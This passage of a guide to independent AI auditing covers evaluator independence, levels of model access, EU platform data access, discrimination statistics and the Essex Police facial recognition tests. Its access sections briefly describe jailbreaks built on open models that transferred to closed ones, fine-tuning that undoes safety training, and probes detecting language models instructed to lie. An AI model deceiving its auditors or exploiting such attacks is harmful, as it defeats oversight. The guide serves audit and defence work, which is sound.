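A university team should declare any company funding for its laboratory, which the Scientific Panel's rules don't address. It should also declare free computing credits and, especially, jobs. A doctoral student testing a company's model may be applying to work there, and the panel's ban on contracts wouldn't cover an application. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, a set of independence rules for AI evaluators, has a similar gap because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He adds that the rules cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

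### The letter on embedded evaluators

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators with employee-level access, and Microsoft's chief executive supported the idea, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). On 18 September the coalition published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

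- Evaluators are meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and don't make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redaction is limited in time and protects only certain critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
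- Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on their funding even then.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, who signed the letter, used to lead an alignment evaluations team at Anthropic. In *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), he said that companies should not be "grading their own homework". The field is so small that a rule against auditors who have worked for an AI company would exclude some of the people, like Duvenaud, who know best where to look for problems.

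The companies responded mainly with programmes of their own. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. These commitments meet much of the letter's wording on independence and access, but its terms on publication proved harder to meet. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from helping other developers. The letter allows redactions for intellectual property, so it is unclear whether these would break its conditions.

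OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The assessors have narrower access than employees. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", but can publicly explain the limits of their work. Transluce's team has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

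The pilot looked much more restrictive than what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI was acting voluntarily, but he also concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge.

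Others doubt the evaluators' independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, identifies shared board members and charitable funders, as well as former AI company staff, among the coalition's members. The letter's ban on ownership and contingent payment wouldn't remove these ties, though they don't show that any particular finding is wrong.

The letter also leaves the companies free to choose their evaluators. A regulator that uses the letter's conditions for an audit should add that the regulator chooses the evaluators and that the company cannot end the work early.

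## Getting access to the system, the data and the computing power

Even if the terms of reference give a university team "access" to the retailer's hiring model, the team may be unable to answer the regulator's question. "Access" could mean a web page that takes an application and returns a ranking, or a full copy of the model and the records it was trained on. The team also needs enough data to run through the model and enough computing power to analyse the results.

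### What each level of access can answer

With black-box access, the team can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the score the model gave each applicant before ranking them. With white-box access, the team can inspect the model's internals, including its weights and its activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes an input.

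Access to a model is separate from access to its documents and training data. A team could have all of the model's weights and still not know which applications the developer trained it on. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls access to this additional material "outside-the-box" access. It includes source code, the developer's own test results and details of how people use the system.

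| Access | What the team can learn about the retailer's model | What it still can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Whether women rank lower than men, and whether changing one detail of a CV moves an applicant up or down | How the model treats kinds of CV that nobody thought to try |
| Grey-box | How close each applicant came to the top group, and whether a small change shifts the score without changing the rank | How the model arrives at the score |
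| White-box | Whether the model works out an applicant's sex from other details, and which small edits fool it | Where a bias came from, and whether the retailer knew |
| Documents and training data | Whether past hiring decisions could have taught the model a bias, and what the retailer's own tests showed | How the current model treats a new applicant |

A regulator should usually ask for the documents first. They take little computing power to study, and they show which problems the retailer has already found. They may also be the only evidence that the retailer ignored those problems. Training data can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material people had overlooked.

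### The argument that black-box access is not enough

In 2021, while the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated and survey a large body of research that suggests otherwise.

Their basic point is that no team can try every possible CV, so it has to guess which ones might cause trouble. Even if 500 test CVs produce sensible rankings, the model may still react badly to one unusual phrase. With white-box access, the team can calculate gradients, which show how the model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. It can then follow the gradients towards an input that makes the model fail, while a black-box team would have to keep guessing. Several of the most effective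 attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way. Researchers developed them on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and then found that they also worked on the closed ones.

Outputs can also mislead an auditor about where a problem lies. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked its reply. A black-box auditor can't switch the filter off to find out which. A hiring model could pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning. Asking a language model to explain its decision doesn't help much, since its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the decision.

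Access to a model's internals can sometimes support a stronger conclusion than any number of queries. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to users by agreeing with their politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it didn't. But if a classifier trained on the chatbot's activations can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the chatbot probably lacks the information it would need to pander. The team could run the same test on the retailer's model to see whether its activations reveal an applicant's sex.

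White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Researchers have found that a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. This matters a great deal for a model whose weights might leak or whose customers can fine-tune it, but hardly matters for the retailer's model.

Casper and colleagues' argument is much stronger for security than for discrimination, because most of their evidence concerns attacks and the study of internals. Even for security, they concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, that human-written prompts are among the most effective, and that methods for interpreting internals are imperfect. They also don't measure how much each level of access improves an audit, which a regulator would want to know before fighting a company for access.

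### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this in November 2026. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that receives whatever an auditor would see and learns to produce the finding. Then they varied three things together:

- Access: how far into the model the probe could see. A neural network processes an input in successive layers, so the probe started with the final output and then got the probabilities or raw score behind it, followed by the hidden layers, from the one nearest the output inward.
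- Data: how many queries and responses the probe had to work with.
- Computing power: how large the probe was, counted in parameters.

For three audit tasks, the researchers ran each combination of access depth and number of queries 64 times and drew lines through the combinations that did equally well. If a line connects deep access and few queries with shallow access and many queries, an auditor can substitute one combination for the other.

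**Estimating a fairness gap.** The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and deliberately made some more biased than others. Each classifier took five inputs, one of which marked a person's group. The probe had to estimate each classifier's demographic parity gap from 4 to 100 queries. Using more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

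The likely reason is that the gap depends only on the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them. A hundred wouldn't be enough for the retailer, though. If 10% of men and 8% of women reach the top group, the team would need records for roughly 1,600 applicants of each sex for the 95% confidence interval around that two-point gap to exclude zero.

**Detecting manipulated answers.** The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer. For some queries, the developer returned the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the answer flipped but the confidence stayed about the same. The researchers measured how well the probe detected these false responses using AUROC, the probability that it rates a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.50 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

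When the probe saw only yes/no outputs, its score stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind each answer raised the probe's score by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it still carried details of the input that later layers had lost. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

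Together, those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, although that average includes probes trained on a single query per model. Deep access gives an auditor a chance of catching this kind of cheating, but is far from a guarantee.

The researchers tested lie detection on four real language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, where the number is the size in billions of parameters. They used the probe to identify lies among replies from a public dataset in which the models had sometimes been instructed to deceive.

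Seeing one hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Data could make up for much of the missing access, but not all of it:

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, which was also the only model where using deeper layers kept improving the score. Access requirements based on a study of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

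The most useful result for a regulator is probably that the probe did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, it scored 0.99 on the kind it was trained on and 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user states a harmful intent. On one kind, where a model under pressure gives a different answer than it normally would, the probe did no better than chance on Llama and Mistral.

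More data often made these results slightly worse, and more access also made them worse for some kinds of lie. The researchers suggest that the probe had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which is missing when a model lies for another reason. A company could therefore give auditors everything they asked for and still pass, because the auditors had trained their detector on different kinds of lie from those the company's model tells.

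### How far the results reach

The fairness and manipulation tasks used tiny models with synthetic data. A hiring model that reads whole CVs has far more than five inputs, and data from real applicants is much messier. The lie detection task used real language models, but with benchmark data and a single audit objective.

The probes also had advantages that a real auditor lacks. In the fairness task, they learned from 1,155 models whose true gaps the researchers already knew. Many of the results show the best of 64 runs, and a real auditor wouldn't know which run was best. But a better method might achieve more with the same resources, so Goyal and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

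The study doesn't test Casper and colleagues' strongest claims, because it leaves out gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning, training data and documents. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which a team with a language model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. Since the successful team had both the weights and the data, the comparison can't show which of them explains its success.

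The two papers therefore conflict less than they might seem to. Black-box access with plenty of data is often enough to measure a gap in outcomes, but it is a poor way to rule out rare failures or catch a company that cheats.

### What to ask the audited organisation for

Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. A regulator can then negotiate by accepting more of one in place of another. If the retailer refuses to show the model's internals, the regulator could instead accept complete outcome records and a large number of queries when auditing for discrimination. It shouldn't accept the same trade if it suspects that the retailer is giving the auditors false answers, because in the experiment no number of yes/no outputs made up for the missing access.

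For the claim about shop-floor jobs, the team should ask for:

- every application from the period, with the score, the rank and the interview decision
- the right to submit altered applications, with a stated minimum number and no daily limit that makes it unreachable
- the retailer's own test results and a description of the training data
- a right to request the model's internals if the results don't add up.

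An ordinary laptop is enough for this audit, which compares the selection rates of a few thousand applicants, but auditing a large language model takes far more computing power. At the usual precision, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes of memory, more than most laboratory computers have, and the team has to load all of them to read a single activation. The terms of reference should therefore specify who provides the machines. If the audited organisation provides them, it should not be able to see which tests the team runs.

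### Applying for platform data in the EU

A regulator can often order an organisation to hand over data. Academics who start an audit themselves usually can't. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, gives them one route through Article 40, to non-public data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 40 doesn't cover an ordinary retailer's hiring model.

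The process has seven steps. Most come from guidance by Ireland's media regulator, which handles most applications because most of the big platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

1. Check whether public data would be enough. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells researchers to do this first, and to request public data directly from the platform.
2. Work out which non-public data to request. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, but Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial, according to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Researchers partly have to imagine what a platform might hold.
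3. Gather evidence on seven criteria. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must show that they need the specific data and time frames, and that the research will contribute to understanding systemic risks in the EU, such as damage to elections, and how well platforms reduce them. They must also commit to publishing the results free of charge.
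4. Apply through the online portal described in Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The application goes to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the Act, either in the researcher's country or in the platform's. A study of three platforms needs three applications.
5. Wait for a decision, for around 80 working days. The coordinator in the platform's country decides. If the researcher applied through a different coordinator, that one only gives an opinion.
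6. If the application succeeds, the deciding coordinator makes the applicant a vetted researcher and sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
7. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can say that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide.

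### An application that failed

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, applied for TikTok data with a colleague on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to know how paid influencers and live streams had spread political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably supply, and non-public data such as reported content, reshares outside the platform and internal moderation guidelines.

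The team included two computer scientists and a legal scholar, and two of the three had taken part in a European Research Council pilot of this procedure. They applied through the Dutch coordinator, but the Irish coordinator made the decision and refused the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi explain that they had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers, although they only had to show that they worked full time at universities. They had submitted documents in a language that the deciding authority did not officially use. The Irish coordinator also wanted more information about their independence from commercial interests, their security measures, the data and time frames they had requested, and what they would publish without exposing personal data.

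They had written the application to the standard that had won them research grants, but concluded that they should have treated it as a legal procedure. They advise others to involve the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Universities that work together also need contracts that settle who is liable for a data leak. They blame themselves for much of this, perhaps more than they should, since they applied when the authorities had published little of their guidance.

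### What Article 40 has produced so far

By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and the topics included illegal content, transparency in advertising and AI features. The Commission said the coordinators were still assessing the applications.

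Four months later, at a conference in Hamburg on 16 September, Weller said that coordinators had not approved any applications to obtain non-public data this way, according to Bruns's notes. Coordinators review each application closely, often over several rounds of questions, and expect researchers to meet the international information security standards ISO 27001 and 27002. GESIS now advises applicants.

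The rules on access to public data have had more success because the Commission has enforced them. The Commission has opened several proceedings, accepted commitments from AliExpress, and issued its first decision and fine against X.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the data access rules now also cover ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

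Researchers could then ask for records of how ChatGPT's search works in practice, such as internal experiments with new features. Article 40 only covers data, though, so anyone who wants to inspect the model's weights would do better to rely on the Commission's powers under Article 92 of the AI Act.

For a regulator that wants an audit, Article 40 is a poor substitute for its own powers. It requires researchers to publish their results, which could be awkward during a confidential investigation, and it covers systemic risks but not every breach of the law. Goanta and Iamnitchi question whether it suits forensic work that resembles commissioned research. In *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, van de Kerkhof (2025) notes that authorities that enforce the Digital Services Act can also request data directly under another part of Article 40.

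### Trade secrets and personal data

Companies usually object to access because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. The retailer's applicants didn't agree to let researchers see their health information, and a developer that spent heavily on a model has good reason to fear that a copy will leak. Even ordinary queries carry some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite studies in which outsiders used queries to work out characteristics of a model or to train another model on its answers.

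Companies sometimes raise these objections selectively. Weller pointed out that platforms called their data too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling it to customers. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a bigger risk to its secrets than auditors are, because rival developers keep trying to hire them. A regulator should therefore ask the company exactly what could leak and how, and then choose a safeguard against that risk.

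With **remote access**, the model stays on the company's servers, and the auditors send it instructions through a research interface. In principle they can run any test that white-box access allows, but they can't copy the weights. Deciding what the interface may return is hard. A small subset of the weights would probably be harmless to share, but some combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes over particular requests. In 2024 they described designing a flexible, comprehensive and secure interface as an open research problem.

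**Queries built on mock data.** The auditors write their tests using an imitation of the model and data, then submit the code to run on the real versions. The retailer, for example, could supply 1,000 invented applications with the same columns as the real ones. The auditors would receive only the results, so nobody outside the retailer would read a real CV.

This works well for a question the team has already defined, but less well for exploring, because invented records won't contain the oddities of the real ones. Someone other than the retailer should run the code or watch it run, so that the team doesn't have to trust that the retailer used the real data. The results should also leave out very small groups, because if only one person over 60 applied in a given week, the average score for that group would reveal that person's score.

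In **secure rooms**, auditors work on site, on machines that keep the data and the model inside, and take out only results that someone has checked. This gives them the most freedom to follow up on unexpected findings. Casper and colleagues compare this arrangement to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

It is also the most expensive option for a university, because staff have to travel and can't easily fit the work around teaching. Whoever checks the results before release has a lot of power over the report, so the regulator should check them itself or appoint someone neutral. The check should cover only personal data and trade secrets and have a deadline.

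Law can support all of these arrangements. Financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts under non-disclosure clauses, professional standards and conflict-of-interest rules, and they face penalties for misusing the information. Auditors of AI systems could agree to similar terms.

For the retailer, mock data and a secure room would work well together. The team could write most of its code at the university using the mock data, have the regulator run it on the real applications, and visit the secure room for a few days to investigate anything strange. First, though, the regulator should order the retailer to keep a working copy of version 4.2 and its records, because the spring retraining could replace the model while the lawyers are still arguing about access.

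## Testing for discrimination

Once it has the retailer's records, the university team can test whether the hiring model puts a group of applicants at a disadvantage. The terms of reference should already have fixed the outcome and the groups. The team then has to find out who belongs to each group, draw a sample, compute a measure, state the uncertainty and look for causes.

Suppose the regulator wants to compare two ethnic groups. The model passes 300 of 1,000 applicants in group A on to recruiters, and 90 of 400 in group B. These rates, 30% and 22.5%, are easy to calculate, but only after somebody has worked out which applicants belong to which group.

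### When nobody recorded the groups

Many employers never ask applicants about ethnicity or disability, so the team can send them a confidential survey. People's own descriptions are usually the best evidence. But applicants who expect discrimination may be less willing to answer, so the team should also report how often non-respondents passed. If their pass rate was very different from the respondents' rate, the survey may not represent everyone who applied.

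The team could also estimate ethnicity. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses census data on how common a surname is in each ethnic group and on the ethnic makeup of the person's neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each group. These estimates are acceptable for statistics about thousands of people but far too unreliable for decisions about individuals.

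Random mistakes in these estimates make the gap between the groups' pass rates look smaller. Suppose the team assigns a random 10% of each group to the other group. It then labels 940 people A, 40 of whom are from group B, and the measured gap shrinks from 7.5 percentage points to about 5.6. Other mistakes can exaggerate the gap. If the method tends to mislabel people from group B who live in wealthy areas, and those people also pass more often, the rest of group B will have a lower pass rate than the whole group. The team should therefore survey a few hundred applicants and check its estimates against their answers.

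Matched CVs avoid the problem because the team invents the applicants and decides what their names suggest. They show how a name affects the model's output, but they don't show how real applicants fared. EU and UK data protection law gives data on ethnicity special protection, so the regulator's lawyers should approve the method before the team collects or estimates any.

### Drawing the sample

The team doesn't need to sample the retailer's applications if it can get all of them. Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggested that more records help more than deeper access for measuring a gap. If someone has to read each application by hand, the team, not the retailer, should draw them at random and take a larger share of the smaller group.

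Auditors can easily overlook people whom the online form rejected before their applications reached the model. They can also mistakenly count each application as a separate person, but 30 applications from one person with the same CV provide much less information than applications from 30 people.

### Three kinds of measure

The selection-rate ratio here is 22.5% divided by 30%, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection procedure has an adverse impact on a group. The guidelines that contain the rule also let agencies act on a smaller difference if it is statistically and practically significant, and discount a larger one based on very few people.

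The demographic parity gap is 30% minus 22.5%, or 7.5 percentage points.

Differences in error rates require more information, because the team has to know which decisions were wrong. Suppose a later assessment finds that 400 applicants in group A and 100 in group B could have done the job well:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1,000 | 400 |
| Suitable applicants | 400 | 100 |
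| Suitable applicants who pass | 240 | 60 |
| Unsuitable applicants who pass | 60 | 30 |
| Everyone who passes | 300 | 90 |

In each group, the model rejects 40% of suitable applicants and passes 10% of unsuitable ones, so its error rates are identical even though its selection-rate ratio fails the four-fifths rule. But 80% of the people who pass in group A are suitable, compared with only 67% in group B, so by a third standard the model is less reliable for group B.

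The retailer can't equalise the pass rates without making the error rates unequal. To give group B a 30% pass rate, the model would have to pass 30 more of its applicants. If they were all suitable, the model would reject only 10% of group B's suitable applicants but still reject 40% of group A's. If they were all unsuitable, it would pass 20% of the unsuitable applicants in group B but only 10% in group A. Any mixture of suitable and unsuitable applicants would also leave at least one error rate unequal.

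ProPublica's finding that the reoffending score had unequal error rates led to a dispute of this kind. The company that sold the score replied that a given score meant about the same risk for Black and white defendants. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that a score can't generally satisfy both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates, unless its predictions are perfect.

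Measuring a hiring model's errors also requires someone to decide which applicants were "suitable". If the retailer's managers did that and underrated group B, the equal error rates in the table would only show that the model reproduced their judgements equally well for both groups. Pass rates don't depend on the managers' judgement, so they are worth reporting even when the law gives more weight to errors.

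### How sure the team can be

The 95% confidence interval for the 7.5-point gap runs from about 2.5 to 12.5 points. It excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The interval for the ratio runs from about 0.61 to 0.92. The team can be fairly confident that group B passes less often, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8.

With a tenth of the applicants and the same rates, 30 of 100 people in group A pass and 9 of 40 in group B. The interval for the gap now runs from about -8 to 23 points. The data are compatible with group B doing better and with a gap three times as large as the one measured, so they don't show whether group B is at a disadvantage. The retailer might report "no significant difference", but the regulator should not treat that as evidence that the model is fair.

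Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With a million applicants split evenly between the groups, a 0.2-point gap at these pass rates would be statistically significant (unlikely to arise if there were no real difference) but might not matter to anyone. A team that compares 20 pairs of groups at the 5% level should also expect about one false alarm even if the model treats everybody alike, so the team should decide beforehand which comparisons count.

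### Essex Police's cameras

Essex Police, in England, has used live facial recognition since August 2024. Software from the Israeli company Corsight compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. It gives each comparison a score and alerts officers if the score reaches a threshold, which the force set at 55.

The force commissioned Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge to test the system. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past the cameras during live deployments in Chelmsford. The researchers knew which actors were on the watchlist, so they could count the people the system missed, which police can't do in normal use. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the system correctly identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist. False matches were very rare.

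The system recognised men more often than women and was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. In *Equality impact assessment*, the force's own review, Jennings (2026) reports that the system recognised about ten more people in every hundred among Black participants than among white participants. The disparity is unusual because the system worked better for the group that may be worse off. Bland told Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that an offender who walks past these cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black.

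False matches are harder to judge. There were six, and four involved Black people, who accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. If the false matches were independent and race made no difference, four or more of the six would involve Black people only about 3% of the time. But 188 people produced all the observations, and one actor who resembled somebody on the watchlist could have set off several alerts. The Cambridge report called the finding suggestive but not conclusive. Jennings writes that there was no disparity in incorrect identification, but six cases can't establish that either.

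### A second test with a different answer

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a test of the same company's software on street footage from London and Cardiff. The footage, recorded in summer 2022, shows 401 volunteers and extras each walking past police cameras about ten times. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, ran the recordings through the software with about 180,000 police custody photographs added to the watchlist. The software recognised 89% of the people it should have.

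Recognition rates ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, but the laboratory found no statistically significant difference by ethnicity or sex at threshold 55. For Black and white people overall, its figures give a gap of 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about -1 to 7. This gap is probably smaller than the one in Cambridge's test, but the result doesn't show that there is no gap, so the two studies disagree less than the lack of a significant difference suggests.

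The verdict also depends on which groups are compared. Black men and white men differed by 7.8 points, with an interval of about 3 to 13. They were the highest and lowest of six groups, so choosing them after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence, but even a standard correction for all 15 possible pairs leaves the result close to the 5% significance threshold. The laboratory compared all six groups in a single test and made no such correction. It also warns that more of the Black volunteers came on the day with the best results, so part of the difference may come from the conditions that day.

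The much bigger puzzle is why one test found 51% and the other 89%. The laboratory's footage came from bright summer days, and the software compared it with good photographs taken on the same day. Cambridge tested live in February. Those differences could matter a lot, since the laboratory's own results varied from 84% to 93% between days. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that the county's ethics committee told the force not to ignore either study and suggested bringing the two teams together to explain the difference. Essex Police's later account, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), doesn't explain it. If Cambridge's recordings still exist, running them through the laboratory's offline procedure would be a good way to find the reason.

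### Choosing a threshold

The researchers also gave the force conflicting advice. Essex Police says that Cambridge suggested a threshold below 55, and that lowering the threshold can reduce bias in correct identifications. But in the National Physical Laboratory's test, a lower threshold produced unequal false alerts. At 50, with the full watchlist, the software falsely matched Black women on 2.7% of their walks and white people on none. At 40, the figures were 10.2% for Black women and 0.24% for white women.

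Lowering the threshold didn't narrow the recognition gap in that test, either. The recognition rate for Black people was 3.2 percentage points higher than for white people at thresholds of both 55 and 40. The differences between ethnic groups were statistically significant only at 40, because individual results varied less at that threshold.

At a threshold of 55, three people, none of them white, triggered a total of only seven false alerts. The laboratory acknowledged that this was too few to reveal a difference between groups. It still classed the system as equitable at that threshold, because its criteria count a difference against the system only if it is statistically significant. That rule makes a smaller test easier to pass, so a regulator should instead set the largest difference it would tolerate and require enough data to rule out anything larger.

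The widely repeated false alert rate of one in 57,000 is also less reliable than it looks. The laboratory measured a rate of 0.17% with its very large watchlist, then divided by 100 to estimate the rate for a list of 1,800, which is close to the size Essex uses. The scaling is reasonable, but the estimate is still based on those three people.

The force took advice from the police's chief scientific adviser and kept the threshold at 55.

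### The regulator's audit

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited Essex Police in November 2025 and published the result in March 2026. It gave the force's live facial recognition a "reasonable" assurance rating for data protection and disclosed that the force had paused deployments over potential accuracy and bias risks. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the ICO told the force to reduce those risks before resuming deployments.

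| Investigation | What it examined | What it could show | What it couldn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 188 actors passing live cameras in Chelmsford | How often the system recognised people in Essex's own working conditions | Whether false matches differ by ethnicity, since there were only six |
| National Physical Laboratory | Footage of 401 people, run offline | How one version of the software performs at many thresholds on a standard dataset | How Essex's cameras, weather and photographs change the result |
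| ICO | The force's compliance with data protection law | Whether the force had suitable policies and controls | How accurately the software recognises each group |

The "reasonable" rating therefore doesn't contradict Cambridge's findings. The ICO says in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that all forces should routinely test for bias, including bias from the make-up of the watchlist. Essex Police doesn't normally record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists, so nobody can work out the combined effect of the recognition gap and the choice of who is put on them.

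The force commissioned the Cambridge study of its own system, which is usually a reason for suspicion. But the researchers reported a result the force can't have wanted, and the force published it, but not until 13 months after the test.

### What caused the errors

Essex Police traced its first false alert, in October 2024, to a thumbnail picture on the watchlist. Three more followed in August 2025, and the force stopped deployments on the day of the last one. On its website, the force blames poor-quality images for all four. But Jennings describes the last image as well above the recommended file size. It showed a missing child from the side, and the software gave the match a score of 75. In the laboratory, which used good frontal photographs, no false alert scored above 61, so a higher threshold might not have prevented this one.

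*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) tested how image conditions affect errors, using computer-generated faces so that the researchers could alter the image without changing the person. Blur, an awkward pose and low resolution increased errors, more for some race and gender groups than for others. Software with similar error rates across groups in a test with good photographs can therefore have unequal error rates when used with a real watchlist.

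Corsight says it has since reduced the disparity, and Essex Police now rejects very small images. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports 22 further deployments and 353,000 attempted matches. The results are encouraging about false alerts, but they don't measure the original disparity, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised.

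### Paired adverts

Researchers can also test for discrimination when a company gives them no data on its users. Anyone can buy an advert on Facebook, and the platform tells advertisers roughly who saw it. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought adverts for different jobs and housing and ran them at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, so the advertiser's targeting couldn't explain any difference in who saw them.

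The audiences for job adverts differed by gender and race. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% men, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% women, and adverts for jobs with taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black.

Facebook didn't report the race of people who saw an advert, so the researchers inferred it from location. They used public voter records from North Carolina, which include race, to build an audience of white voters from some areas and Black voters from others. They could then use Facebook's report on where people saw the advert to work out each viewer's likely race. The researchers repeated the test with the areas swapped, in case location itself affected the results.

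To find the cause, they made images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank picture but software could still read it. The audiences remained skewed. Users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's automated analysis of the images must have influenced who saw the adverts.

A company could attribute a gender skew between adverts for lumber jobs and cashier jobs to differences in the qualifications needed. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) addressed this by comparing adverts for jobs that need similar qualifications. One pair of adverts was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where most are women. Facebook showed the Domino's advert to a larger share of men than the Instacart advert. LinkedIn showed no significant gender skew, so a platform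 evidently can deliver job adverts without one.

### The Meta settlement

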